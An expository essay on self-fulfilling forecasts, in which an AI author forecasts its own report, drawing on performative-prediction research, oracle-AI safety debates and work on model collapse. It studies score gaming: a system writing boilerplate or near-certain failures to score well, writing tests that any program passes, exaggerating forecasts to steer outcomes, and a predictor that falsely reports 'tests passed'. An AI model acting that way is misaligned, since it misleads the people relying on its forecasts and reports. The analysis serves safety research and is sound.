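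Even a simple machine without free will can defeat predictions that it receives. Ismael imagines a box that flashes red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". Oldenquist's machine reads predictions from punched cards and does x if the card predicts y, and y if the card predicts x. Someone who knows how it works can insert the card predicting x while privately expecting y, and will be right. A correct forecast is therefore possible, but nobody can give it to the machine on a card. A contrary author has a harder problem when forecasting its own text, because it can't hide its expectation from itself.

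### Vague forecasts and several forecasters

Scriven accepts that less specific forecasts are more likely to hold. If a report could have any of a hundred titles, a forecast that it won't have title 37 is very likely to be right, provided the author only tries to falsify forecasts that predict a single title. An author that wants to falsify every forecast it reads will choose title 37. The only forecast such an author can't falsify is one that covers every option, for instance that the report will have one of the hundred titles.

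Precise forecasts are also easier to falsify by accident or with little effort. An author can falsify a forecast of the exact word count by adding one word, but it may have to write several more paragraphs to falsify "under ten pages". Scriven argues that people can falsify forecasts of frequencies too, by swapping the percentages. An author forecast to recommend closure in 70% of its reports can recommend it in 30% instead. Swapping fails when the forecast is 50%, but the author could still choose a different frequency.

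When there are several forecasters, a contrary author may also be unable to prove them all wrong. Scriven points out that someone choosing among n options can falsify at most n − 1 forecasts that each name a different option. If one manager predicts that the plant will close and another predicts that it will stay open, the author has to prove one of them right.

### A book that its reader fails to refute

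Alvin Goldman's story of a "book of life", from a 1968 paper, shows that a reader who sets out to falsify a forecast may not succeed. Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* reprints it at length. Goldman finds an old library book with his own name as its title, which describes his life accurately up to the present minute, 3:03. He turns to the entry for 3:21, which reads "He is reading this sentence", and decides to refute the book by not reading that sentence at that time. He closes the book, then rereads an earlier passage and becomes lost in memories. When he comes to himself, he mistakenly believes that the entry was for 3:19 and that he has already won. He opens the book to check and reads the sentence at 3:21, as the book predicted.

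Goldman wanted to show that a world containing accurate written predictions of people's acts could look much like the real one. He does show that reading a forecast of one's own act doesn't automatically make it false. But the book of predictions in his example is right only because Goldman misremembers a time, and a working red-and-green box wouldn't have such an error. Ismael compares cases like this with stories in which a time traveller tries to kill his grandfather and slips on a banana peel. The story isn't contradictory, but something has to go wrong with every attempt. Similarly, whoever wrote Goldman's book would have had to find entries that would still be true after Goldman read them.

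A forecast of a report's full text is more likely to be right if the author doesn't want to refute it, because an author who reads the forecast before writing and likes it can hand it in unchanged. If the author always changes at least one word of a draft, any full-text forecast the author reads will be wrong, but the author can still correctly forecast that the report will recommend closure.

### Where the circle comes from

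Ismael thinks the difficulty comes from cause and effect, not missing information. A forecaster can work out what the red-and-green box will do when somebody else chooses the input. But if the forecaster's own prediction is the input, it would have to predict that prediction to calculate the outcome. More data and faster computers don't help. She adds that a deterministic world doesn't guarantee a perfect forecaster inside it. However many past events a forecaster has recorded, the outcome may depend on one it hasn't, and it can't confirm from its records that they are complete.

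The same dependence can also make errors impossible. Suppose someone asks an oracle with a display screen, "Is the answer you are about to display 'yes'?" Both "yes" and "no" are right. Nothing about the world then constrains the oracle's answer, so Ismael says it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. If the question is instead whether the answer will be "no", both answers are wrong.

She regards a decision as a self-fulfilling prediction of this kind. People don't always do what they decide to do, but they can't be wrong about having decided it. An author can therefore freely decide to recommend closure, then predict whether its report will do so from how often it carries out such decisions.

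Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, asks what a person should do with a forecast of a choice she is still making. He answers with his principle of acyclicity, under which reasons for choosing an option may refer to the available options but not to the choosing itself. In his example, Eve's friend Clive wants to borrow $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 in interest. Cassandra, who has a good record of predicting what people will do, warns Eve that Clive probably won't keep his promise, but also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway.

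Eve averages Cassandra's probabilities about Clive with her own, giving Cassandra more weight the better Cassandra's record is. Cassandra has predicted that Eve will lend the money. At a weight of 0.8, lending has a negative expected value, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra wrong and lower her weight to 0.7, at which lending has a positive expected value. If Eve lends the money, Cassandra is right, her weight rises, and Eve should have refused.

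Gaifman replies that Eve can't use Cassandra's reliability to guide a choice and also use that choice to measure Cassandra's reliability. She should leave the prediction about herself out of her reasons and refuse the loan. Other people can still use the prediction, and it will still prove true or false. In a companion case, the prophet Jonah gives someone advice and predicts that she will take it. If she takes it, Jonah's record improves, which seems to give her another reason to take it. This extra reason involves no contradiction, but it is just as circular. Gaifman compares Cassandra's prediction to the sentence "This sentence is false", and Jonah's to "This sentence is true".

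An author with Monday's forecast on file is more likely to repeat Jonah's mistake than Cassandra's. It might recommend closure because it forecast closure, and then treat the match as evidence that it is good at judging plants. Gaifman makes an exception for what he calls signalling, as when someone goes to the airport so that a friend will know she came. The exception would cover an author that keeps to its forecast to look consistent to the manager.

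Except in cases of signalling, Gaifman's principle implies that an author should have a constant response function, and so exactly one correct forecast. Gaifman still denies that the author can work out that forecast while it is deciding, for much the same reasons as Levi and Spohn. He has no objection to a faster friend telling the author what its own settled criterion implies, because the author has then already made its choice and the friend is only saving it some calculation. But someone could still build a system that reads Monday's forecast and writes a report to match it, since the principle concerns how one ought to reason.

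### A sentence that forecasts itself

"This sentence contains five words" is a document that contains a correct prediction of its own length. Any other number would make it false, because replacing "five" with another single word, such as "four" or "nine", doesn't change the length. Counting letters is harder because number words have different lengths, so changing the number can change the total. The table leaves a gap for the number and lists every value that makes the sentence true.

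| Sentence | How the number is written | True for |
|---|---|---|
| This sentence contains … words | as a word | five |
| This sentence has … letters | in words | thirty-one and thirty-three |
| This line has … letters | in words | no number |
| This line has … letters | in digits | 18 |

"This line has twenty-eight letters" has 29 letters, and "This line has twenty-nine letters" has 28. A writer who keeps correcting the number will alternate between the two forever, as would a forecaster who keeps revising a prediction that the author always contradicts. Writing the number in digits avoids the problem because digits don't count as letters. A less exact claim also works, such as "This line has under thirty letters", which has 29.

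Self-reference doesn't by itself rule out a correct forecast. Whether one exists depends on how the author responds to the forecast, just as whether a sentence can correctly state its own letter count depends on how the number word changes the count. A contrary author may have no fixed point, meaning no forecast that is still correct after the author responds to it, while a compliant author has too many. "This sentence has … letters" shows the compliant author's difficulty on a small scale. A writer who starts with "thirty" and corrects the number by counting gets twenty-eight and then thirty-three, which is correct. One who starts with "thirty-two" gets thirty-one, which is also correct. Counting the letters again gives no reason to prefer either.

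## What accuracy scores reward in an author who forecasts

A score can give an author a reason to choose one correct forecast over another. For example, if an author recommends closure with exactly the probability q that it forecast, then f(q) = q and any forecast from 0 to 1 is correct.

Suppose the manager grades the forecast by squared error, which is the square of the difference between q and the outcome, counting closure as 1 and keeping the plant open as 0. A lower error is better. With probability q the report recommends closure, and the error is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − q it recommends keeping the plant open, and the error is q². The expected error is therefore

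q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

If the manager uses log loss instead, the same weighting gives −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is the entropy of the outcome.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

When the consultant wrote the report without seeing the forecast, no forecaster could reduce the expected loss below the entropy of the consultant's decision. An author that follows its own forecast sets that entropy itself. To get the best expected score, it will forecast 0 or 1 and then write what it forecast. Both forecasts have an expected loss of zero, so the score gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

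The same holds for a forecast of the whole text. If the system assigns a probability to every possible report and then draws one report from that distribution, its expected log loss is the distribution's entropy. This is zero when a single text has all the probability, whether that text is a careful analysis, a blank page or one word repeated eight thousand times.

Log loss for a text is the sum of the losses for its words. If the system always gives each of two possible next words a probability of one half, each word adds 0.69 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). A report of eight thousand words then has a loss of about 5,500 nats, and one half as long has half the loss. A manager who grades the total therefore rewards short reports as well as predictable ones. Grading the average loss per word removes the reward for brevity but still rewards repetition.

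### Boilerplate and trivial programs

An author can reproduce some planned texts more reliably than others. Suppose the system could plan either of two reports on Monday. One is a standard form with the plant's name filled in, which the system would reproduce word for word 99% of the time. The other is a careful report that draws on the accounts and interviews with workers. The system would reproduce that one only 60% of the time, because rereading the accounts on Friday might turn up something new.

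Suppose a manager asks a system for the probability that the report it writes on Friday will match its plan. The honest answer is 0.99 for one report and 0.6 for a more careful one, for which the system rereads the accounts. The expected log losses are 0.056 and 0.673 nats. The careful report's expected loss is twelve times as high, although both forecasts are exactly right. Better forecasting can't reduce that loss. The system could reduce it by not rereading the accounts, but that would make the report worse.

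The gap grows if the forecast must also cover what the system will write when it departs from its plan. If the system is equally likely to write any of a thousand variants when it does, the expected loss rises to 3.44 for the careful report but only to 0.13 for the boilerplate.

An author writing code has a similar choice. Suppose a developer asks the system how likely its next program is to pass its tests. A serious attempt would pass 60% of the time, which again gives an expected log loss of 0.673. A program that prints the same line whatever its input would fail 99% of the time, provided the tests check its output, and forecasting that failure gives an expected loss of 0.056. Entropy is the same for a probability of 0.01 as for 0.99, so an author graded only on its forecasts does as well with a program that almost always fails as with one that almost always passes. Rewarding passed tests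 would fix this unless the system also writes the tests, because it could then write tests that any program passes.

### When the author controls only part of the outcome

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the system's recommendation goes out unchanged on Friday and a 40% chance that an editor substitutes her own, which is equally likely to be either option. If the system follows its forecast, the response function is f(q) = 0.6q + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 + 0.6q.

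The only correct forecast is 0.5, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the system forecasts 1, the report recommends closure with probability 0.8, and the expected squared error is 0.2. A forecast of 0 scores the same. Both forecasts are wrong by 20 percentage points but score better than the correct one, because making the report more predictable reduces the expected error by more than the exaggeration adds.

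Whether this happens depends on the slope of the response function, which is how much the true probability changes for each unit of change in the forecast. For any response function of the form f(q) = 0.5 + a(q − 0.5), the expected squared error is

0.25 + (1 − 2a)(q − 0.5)².

The honest forecast of 0.5 has the lowest expected error if the slope a is below one half, while forecasts of 0 and 1 have the lowest if a is above one half. If a is exactly one half, every forecast has an expected error of 0.25, so the score does not reward honesty.

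Log loss limits the exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. A forecast of 1 now has an infinite expected loss, because there is a 20% chance of an outcome the system gave zero probability. With f(q) = 0.2 + 0.6q, the best forecasts are about 0.84 and 0.16. A forecast of 0.84 leads to closure about 70% of the time and has an expected loss of 0.665, slightly better than the 0.693 for an honest forecast.

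### How far the best forecast lies from the truth

The editor example is not a freak case. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the best expected score once its own effect on the outcome counts. They prove that, whichever strictly proper scoring rule one uses, such a forecast can differ from the only correct one. ("Strictly" means that no other forecast ties with the true belief when forecasts have no effect.)

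Their proof starts from the response function f(q) = q, where every forecast is correct. For any forecast p strictly between 0 and 1, some other forecast scores better, because strictly proper rules reward confident forecasts that turn out to be right. They then move the response function slightly towards p, so that p becomes the only fixed point. If the change is small enough, the other forecast becomes slightly less accurate but still scores better than p.

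They also show that if one draws a smooth response function at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best forecast will almost never be a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question graded by squared error, the reason is visible in a single equation. If the best forecast q is strictly between 0 and 1, then

q − f(q) = (slope of f at q) × (q − 0.5).

The left side is how far the forecast overstates the true probability. It is zero only if q is 0.5 or the slope is zero, meaning that a small change in the forecast would not change the true probability. Suppose f(q) = 0.6 + 0.25q, a weaker response than the editor's. The correct forecast is 0.8, but the best-scoring one is 0.95, which leads to a true probability of about 0.84.

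It also follows that the error is at most half of the steepest slope. Oesterheld and colleagues computed the best forecasts for many linear response functions and found that errors reach this limit for slopes up to one half. They then tested 1,000 randomly generated response functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 gave a result within their time limit. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting true probabilities was 0.10, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These are toy functions, so they are little evidence of how steeply any real author responds to its own forecasts.

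A forecast can also be nearly accurate and still far from the fixed point. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the response function starts at 0.024 and rises with a slope of 0.97 until it reaches 0.8, where it levels off. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which has an expected squared error of 0.16. A forecast of 0 leads to the event only 2.4% of the time, so its expected squared error is 0.024. Suppose the event is that Friday's report recommends closure. A manager who checks the system's record will find that it is almost always right when it rules closure out, but she can't tell from the record that an honest forecast of 0.8 would have led to closure four times in five.

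Changing the scoring rule helps in some cases. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that keep the best forecast as close to the truth as one likes, if one knows how steep the response function can be. The stakes under these rules grow exponentially with the forecast, and they prove that stakes must vary exponentially under any rule with such a guarantee. To keep errors within one percentage point for slopes up to 0.6, a rule of this kind must penalize a small error near two thirds about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error as small as one likes. The manager could use an exponential rule for the recommendation, but would get careless forecasts wherever the stakes are low. The rule would not work for the full text of a report, which has far more than three possible versions.

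### Maximizing a score or reporting a belief that survives

All of these distortions arise when a system compares forecasts by the score each would earn after influencing the outcome. A system could instead report any forecast it would still believe after issuing it. In the editor example, the score maximizer forecasts 0 or 1, while the second system forecasts 0.5. If f(q) = q, the score maximizer again forecasts 0 or 1, but the second system can forecast 0.7, toss a coin weighted 70 to 30 on Friday, and have no reason to change anything.

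Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced this distinction to machine learning in 2020, in the paper that named performative prediction. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data it brings about, and performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on that same data. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a strictly proper rule scores a probability, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

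One way to reach a stable forecast is to correct it repeatedly, as with the consultant's response function. In the editor example, a system that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.74, 0.64 and 0.59, and approaches 0.5. This procedure doesn't take into account that a more extreme forecast would make the report easier to predict. At 0.5, the system's expected squared error is 0.05 higher than a score maximizer's, so a company that tested several systems on live questions and kept the most accurate would tend to choose the maximizer. Gradient-based training, which adjusts a model in small steps, needn't favour the maximizer, because it can treat each outcome as unaffected by the forecast.

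Oesterheld and colleagues also found that prediction markets come close to fixed points when each trader has little weight, since no trader can then gain much by moving the outcome. An author forecasting its own report is like a single trader who makes up the whole market.

### Correct forecasts of bad outcomes

A system that reports only beliefs it would still hold after reporting them is at least honest, but its forecasts can still do harm. Stuart Armstrong, who has written about the safety of AI systems that only answer questions, argued in 2019 that self-confirming forecasts can be arbitrarily bad. In his essay *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the charity to predict the donation. Whatever figure it names, he tears up the cheque and gives one pound less. The only accurate prediction is zero, since he can't give less than nothing,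 and the charity gets nothing. If he gives one pound more instead, up to a limit of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The amount on the original cheque makes no difference in either case.

Authors can have habits like the donor's. An author that always writes a page less than it forecast can be right only by forecasting an empty report, however much there is to say about the factory. Likewise, one that always writes a page more, up to a limit of twenty, can be right only by forecasting twenty pages.

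The donor's response has a slope of exactly one, but slopes just below one cause a similar problem. If f(q) = 0.01 + 0.98q, the only correct forecast is 0.5. Changing the 0.01 to 0.015 moves it to 0.75, and changing it to 0.005 moves it to 0.25. A half-point change in the probability of what the author would do anyway therefore moves the correct forecast by 25 points.

Asking for less precision doesn't restore the link to the original cheque. If a forecast within one pound counts as accurate, every figure from zero to £2,000,000 passes. Armstrong notes that the average of these figures equals the amount on the cheque only because he chose that amount. The average would be the same if the cheque had been for £3.

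Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this, and that a self-confirming forecast usually isn't far from what would have happened without it. He worries more about forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the answer is zero, he may assume disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If the answer is ten million, he may look for the one project that could earn so much, put all the company's money into it and succeed.

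When the system forecasts its own report, the forecast can give it ideas. If it lists turning the plant into a warehouse as a possible recommendation on Monday, it has a third option on Friday that it might never have thought of otherwise.

### A predictor that does not recognize itself

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about a general-purpose prediction machine, Abram Demski raised the question of whether a forecaster avoids these problems if it doesn't know it is forecasting itself. An engineer in the story reasons that the machine doesn't separate its answer to a question from the event it expects to see, so the probability of the event given the answer is the probability of an event given itself, which is one. The engineer is right about the author that forecasts 0 or 1 and writes accordingly, but his reasoning fails for a test result or an author like Bob, because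 issuing the answer doesn't guarantee the event.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that such a machine wouldn't seek self-fulfilling forecasts by default. Its model of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic whose forecasts people follow, without identifying that machine as itself. He calls such a predictor a dualist. Looking for a fixed point is an extra step that a plain predictor doesn't have. Maxwell illustrates the step with a stock analyst who believes that a company will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that his column would make investors sell, so he looks for a column that would stay true once people had read it. A plain predictor also can't use its forecast as evidence, because it hasn't made the forecast yet.

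Several commenters disagreed, including evhub, who argued that a predictor with a good model of itself would store its method of prediction twice, once as the method it uses and once as part of its model of the world. Training favours simple models, so it would tend to merge the two copies, and the predictor would then treat the machine in its world model as itself. John_Maxwell replied that a system can notice that two things behave alike without concluding that they are the same thing. Neither tested his claim on a trained system. The dualist view is harder to defend for an author that forecasts its own reports than for a machine that forecasts share prices, because everything the author has written is evidence about how it works.

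Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought the answer depended on what the predictor is graded on. If developers train it on old records, its forecasts can't change the outcomes that grade it, and it gains nothing by recognizing itself. If they grade it on live events, predictors that find self-fulfilling forecasts will do better and survive selection. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out a problem with training on old records. A predictor that takes account of its forecasts' effects and one that ignores them can do equally well on old records, so developers can't use those records to tell which kind they have built, and the difference appears only after people start to act on the forecasts.

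A predictor that ignores those effects can still reach a fixed point. In his follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell describes a predictor that composes a story about the future and revises it until it is plausible. If the story includes a machine that has always been right, any version in which the machine makes a false forecast looks implausible. The predictor therefore adjusts the machine's forecast and the later events until they agree, which finds a fixed point without identifying the machine as itself. He admits that this won't always happen, because a revision that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another less plausible.

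A simpler route is to ask the same question repeatedly. If the manager asks every morning what Friday's report will recommend, the system can treat yesterday's answer as an ordinary fact and predict what the author will do given that the answer is on file. Each new answer then moves the forecast one step along the sequence from 0.9 to 0.74 to 0.64.

Demski added the case of a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts, as long as the prediction is clear enough to follow. The person's behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions become even easier to follow. An author that keeps its old forecasts at hand while writing could likewise produce more and more uniform reports, without aiming for uniformity when it forecasts or writes.

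### What breaks the ties

An author that follows its forecast exactly gets a perfect score for any document it is certain to write, so something other than accuracy must determine which document that is. It is enough for some forecasts to come true more reliably than others. Vanessa Kosoy, commenting on John_Maxwell's post, describes a machine that estimates from past outcomes how often A and B happen, then predicts one or the other at random in those proportions. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts it, and B happens every time the machine predicts it. She argues that the machine will end up always predicting B, even though nothing in it represents the effect of its predictions. In the factory example, the difference in reliability could come from an editor who overturns one in a hundred recommendations to keep the plant open but none to close it.

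The drift can be extremely slow. If the machine starts with no bias toward any outcome and weights all past rounds equally, the number of rounds must grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ for the average share of A to halve. If it instead gives each new outcome a weight of one hundredth, the share would halve in about 7,000 rounds.

A score maximizer responds to such differences immediately. In the bank-run example, 0.1 and 0.9 are both correct forecasts, each with an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 1 does better than either, because it leads to a run with probability 0.946, for an expected error of 0.054. The best forecast at the low end is about 0.03, with an expected error of 0.078. The AI would therefore announce that a run was certain, only because readers' behaviour matches an extremely high forecast a little more closely than an extremely low one. A system that repeatedly replaces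 its forecast with the probability of a run that results from it ends up at 0.1 if it starts below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts above.

The scoring rule can also affect which recommendation the author makes. The exponential rules that keep yes-or-no forecasts nearly honest give better scores to high forecasts than to low ones, even when both are correct. If the manager asks for the probability that the report will recommend closing the plant, an author that follows its forecast scores best by answering 1 and recommending closure. If she asks instead about keeping the plant open, the same author scores best by answering 1 and recommending that.

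The other questions the system has to answer may matter too. If the manager adds up the system's scores over a year, closure helps the system because a closed plant's output is easy to forecast. Rubi and Johannes call a predictor myopic if it considers only the accuracy of the forecast it is making, and non-myopic if it also considers the effect on its other forecasts. They think ordinary training could well produce myopic predictors, but they are unsure and know of no way to make this more likely.

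A predictor's belief about how it chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts can determine which one it gives. The commenter Bunthut won John_Maxwell's prize with the example of a predictor that knows itself only as a metal box on a desk, and believes that the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely his digital records are to survive for a hundred years. The answer depends on how hard he works to protect them, which depends on the forecast. The predictor works out that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since an owner who distrusts digital records will keep paper ones and need paperclips. Because that probability is self-fulfilling, it is also correct, so the predictor gives it. The predictor doesn't want paperclips, but its false belief about how it chooses forecasts has come true.

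A manager who wants a careful report can reward quality as well as accuracy. If the system could reproduce the careful report as reliably as the boilerplate, the two would tie on accuracy, and any reward for quality, however small, would break the tie. If it reproduces the careful report 60% of the time and the boilerplate 99% of the time, the reward has to outweigh the 0.617 nats that the system would save by writing boilerplate.

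## What a text predictor optimizes when it writes and learns from its own text

Scoring a system's forecasts of its own text encourages boilerplate only if somebody compares the forecasts with what it writes and uses the results to change the system. Nobody does this while a language model is writing. Its developers trained it earlier on text by people, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it gave to each next token. When the model is in use, a program draws each token from the model's probabilities, and the parameters stay fixed.

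Drawing tokens one at a time is equivalent to drawing a whole document, because a document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text so far. If the model assigns 0.7 to "closing" after "we recommend", and then 0.5 to "the plant by June", it will continue "we recommend" that way 35% of the time. A perfect model of consultants' reports would write each possible report as often as consultants do, so it would produce boilerplate only as often as they do.

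So the 0.7 is still a forecast of what a human author would write next. A forecast of 1 would have a lower expected loss on the model's own text, but nobody computes that loss while the model writes, so nothing moves the forecast towards 1.

Whoever chooses the program's settings can still make its text more predictable than the human originals. The best-known setting is the temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.3 increases the probability of "closing" from 0.7 to 0.94.

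### A model's own words as evidence

An engineer who writes "the tests passed" has usually run the tests, so a model trained on engineers' reports learns that these words are good evidence about the tests. This causes trouble when the model writes them itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but unable to see where the prize is, picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, because every box the expert opened did.

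The same calculation applies to a report on a program. Let the tests pass half the time, and let human authors write "passed" only when they did. The model hasn't seen the results, so it gives "passed" a probability of 0.5, and the program happens to draw that word. If the model treats the word as it would treat a human author's, Bayes' rule gives

P(tests passed | "passed") = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

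But the draw had nothing to do with the tests, and "passed" was as likely to come up after a failure as after a success. Treating the word as an intervention replaces the 1 and the 0 with the same number:

P(tests passed | do("passed")) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The rest of the report depends on which calculation the model's probabilities reflect. If the probability that the tests passed is 1, the next sentence will likely announce a release date. If it is 0.5, the next sentence might as easily suggest running the tests. The problem is smaller when human authors are careless, but it remains. If they also wrote "passed" after one in every five failures, the first calculation would still give 0.83.

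Ortega and colleagues add that the right calculation depends on what causes what. If opening a box put the prize in it, a model that opened a box could be certain of finding the prize there. Recommendations work this way, because writing "we recommend closing the plant" in a report makes that the report's recommendation. Conditioning and intervening therefore give the same answer for recommendations, but different answers for claims about things the text doesn't control, such as test results or how much closing the plant would save.

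A simulation by Ortega and colleagues shows the error building up. An expert plays five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and picks the best machine in 60% of rounds. A model that imitates the expert doesn't know which machine is best. In three runs of twenty rounds, the model treated its own past choices as evidence of what the expert knew, and in two of them it settled on a wrong machine. In three more runs, it treated its choices as interventions, learned only from the payouts, and was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six runs illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how often it matters.

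*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a version familiar to users of language models. A model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". Once in the text, the name looks like something a knowledgeable author wrote, so the model goes on to treat Maxwell as the author. How much this explains the false statements of real language models is an open question. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the text already contains the relevant facts. A system that runs the tests and can read their output is in the same position as the engineer.

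Correcting the error in training is difficult because a word looks the same whoever wrote it. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating a word the model wrote and the same word from another source as different symbols, so that three yes-or-no symbols can form 64 histories instead of 8. In their training scheme, the model draws its own action, and an expert then reveals what he would have done. The model's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. A stop-gradient prevents training from adjusting the model through the action it drew. The scheme needs an expert who is present and knows the hidden facts. An archive of finished reports isn't enough, because it doesn't record what the engineer would have written after the model's guess.

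Douglas and colleagues tested a simpler remedy, training a model further on its own games. In each game, the model tried to open a padlock with fifteen switches. The first ten positions of the code were always the same and the last five varied. The model had first learned from experts who knew the whole code, so it predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last switches, even though its own attempts usually failed. Training on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, reduced the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18, on a measure that is zero when the two agree. The model now predicted its failures much better, but its accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

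The padlock supplied the labels, and without them the training would have had nothing to correct. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on a corpus that includes its own text will only confirm its delusions.

### Writing as if somebody weaker will finish

Learning from other authors also affects how a model plans ahead. In a card game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they open with a diamond and half of those they open with a heart, so only a third of the winners opened with a diamond.

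When a user asks a model that has learned from these players to continue as a winner would, it opens with a diamond one time in three. After that opening it always plays two more diamonds, because every winner who opened that way did. It could win every game by opening with a diamond, but it wins only two thirds of them because its first move reflects how badly other players finish. Similarly, a model writing a factory report could avoid an ambitious structure that most consultants would botch, even though it could complete that structure itself.

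Retraining on its own winning games fixes this. Diamond openings now win every time and heart openings half the time, so the odds of opening with a diamond double with each round. The probability of a diamond goes from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on an optimal strategy if every move starts with a nonzero probability. They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play to win against random opponents. After two rounds of training on its own games, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it moved second.

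In the card game, all the improvement comes from discarding the losing games. To see what a model learns from its own text alone, one has to train it without that filter.

### Two ways to train on one's own text

Let p be the probability that the model's report recommends closure, and let a single parameter z control it through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so p rises with z. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with z, and training moves z in the direction opposite to the gradient. A training report that recommends closure has a log loss of −ln p and a gradient of −(1 − p). One that recommends keeping the plant open has a loss of −ln(1 − p) and a gradient of p.

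If p is 0.7 but only 30% of human reports recommend closure, the expected gradient on human reports is

0.3 × (−0.3) + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.4.

This is positive, so training lowers p, and keeps lowering it until p reaches 0.3. On the model's own reports, 70% of which recommend closure, the expected gradient is

0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

This is true of any model and any set of documents. Write p(x) for the probability of document x and ∇ for the gradient with respect to all the parameters. The expected gradient of the log loss on the model's own documents is

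Σ p(x) ∇[−ln p(x)] = −Σ ∇p(x) = −∇ Σ p(x) = −∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to one. On average, then, the model has nothing to learn from its own text, whether it writes careful analyses or one word repeated eight thousand times. The loss itself differs between these cases, since repetition has a much lower loss, but the training doesn't move the model towards it.

The derivation treats the frequency of each document as fixed, as a stop-gradient does. The same assumption applies in the ordinary case where a developer saves a model's output to a file and later trains on the file as if somebody else had written it.

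Training can instead take account of the fact that changing the parameters also changes which documents the model writes. The loss is then

L = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

which is the model's entropy, the same quantity that an author minimizes when it chooses its report to suit its forecast. Differentiating gives

∇L = −Σ ∇p(x) ln p(x) − Σ ∇p(x) = −Σ ∇p(x) ln p(x),

where the second sum vanishes for the same reason as before. In the factory example, this gradient is −p(1 − p) ln(p/(1 − p)), or −0.18 at p = 0.7. Training therefore raises p, and continues until closure is nearly certain. A model that starts below 0.5 moves towards keeping the plant open instead. At exactly 0.5 the gradient is zero, but any small departure grows.

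Developers are unlikely to train this way by accident, because a randomly drawn word has no derivative. They have to use reinforcement learning and reward the model for text to which it gave a high probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn more reward. "The model minimizes log loss on its own text" can therefore describe either a procedure that leaves the model unchanged on average or one that drives it towards a single document.

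### Drift without a preference

An expected gradient of zero doesn't keep a model still, because it learns from a finite sample. Take a model that writes one of two documents with probability p and 1 − p. Each round it writes n documents, and its developer sets the new p to the share of them that were the first document. The new p equals the old one on average, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The expected value of p(1 − p), which measures how mixed the output is, therefore shrinks each round to

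p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

Suppose a model writes one of two documents, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and each round it learns to match the frequencies in ten documents it has just written. The average of p(1 − p) across many such models falls by a tenth each round. If the two documents start out equally likely, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.03, after twenty rounds. For any model that can still write both documents, p(1 − p) is at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so by then at least 66% of the models must write only one. Once a model has lost a document, it can't get it back by training on its own text.

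*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that each document's chance of being the survivor of this process equals its initial share. If the careful report starts at 30%, it has a 30% chance of taking over. The result looks like a strong preference for one document, but a rerun could end with the other.

Drift is slow when samples are large. With 10,000 documents a round, twenty rounds reduce the 0.25 only to 0.2495. Suresh and colleagues find that the number of rounds before a word disappears from a model's output is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. By their bound, a word that occurred five times has at least a 63% chance of surviving five rounds and at least about a 10% chance of surviving fifty. A word that occurred a thousand times is almost certain to survive fifty. Drift can therefore remove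 rare phrases and unusual recommendations long before common ones.

Including other data in training can stop the drift. The table gives the expected value of p(1 − p) in the two-document example, starting from ten human documents, five of each kind.

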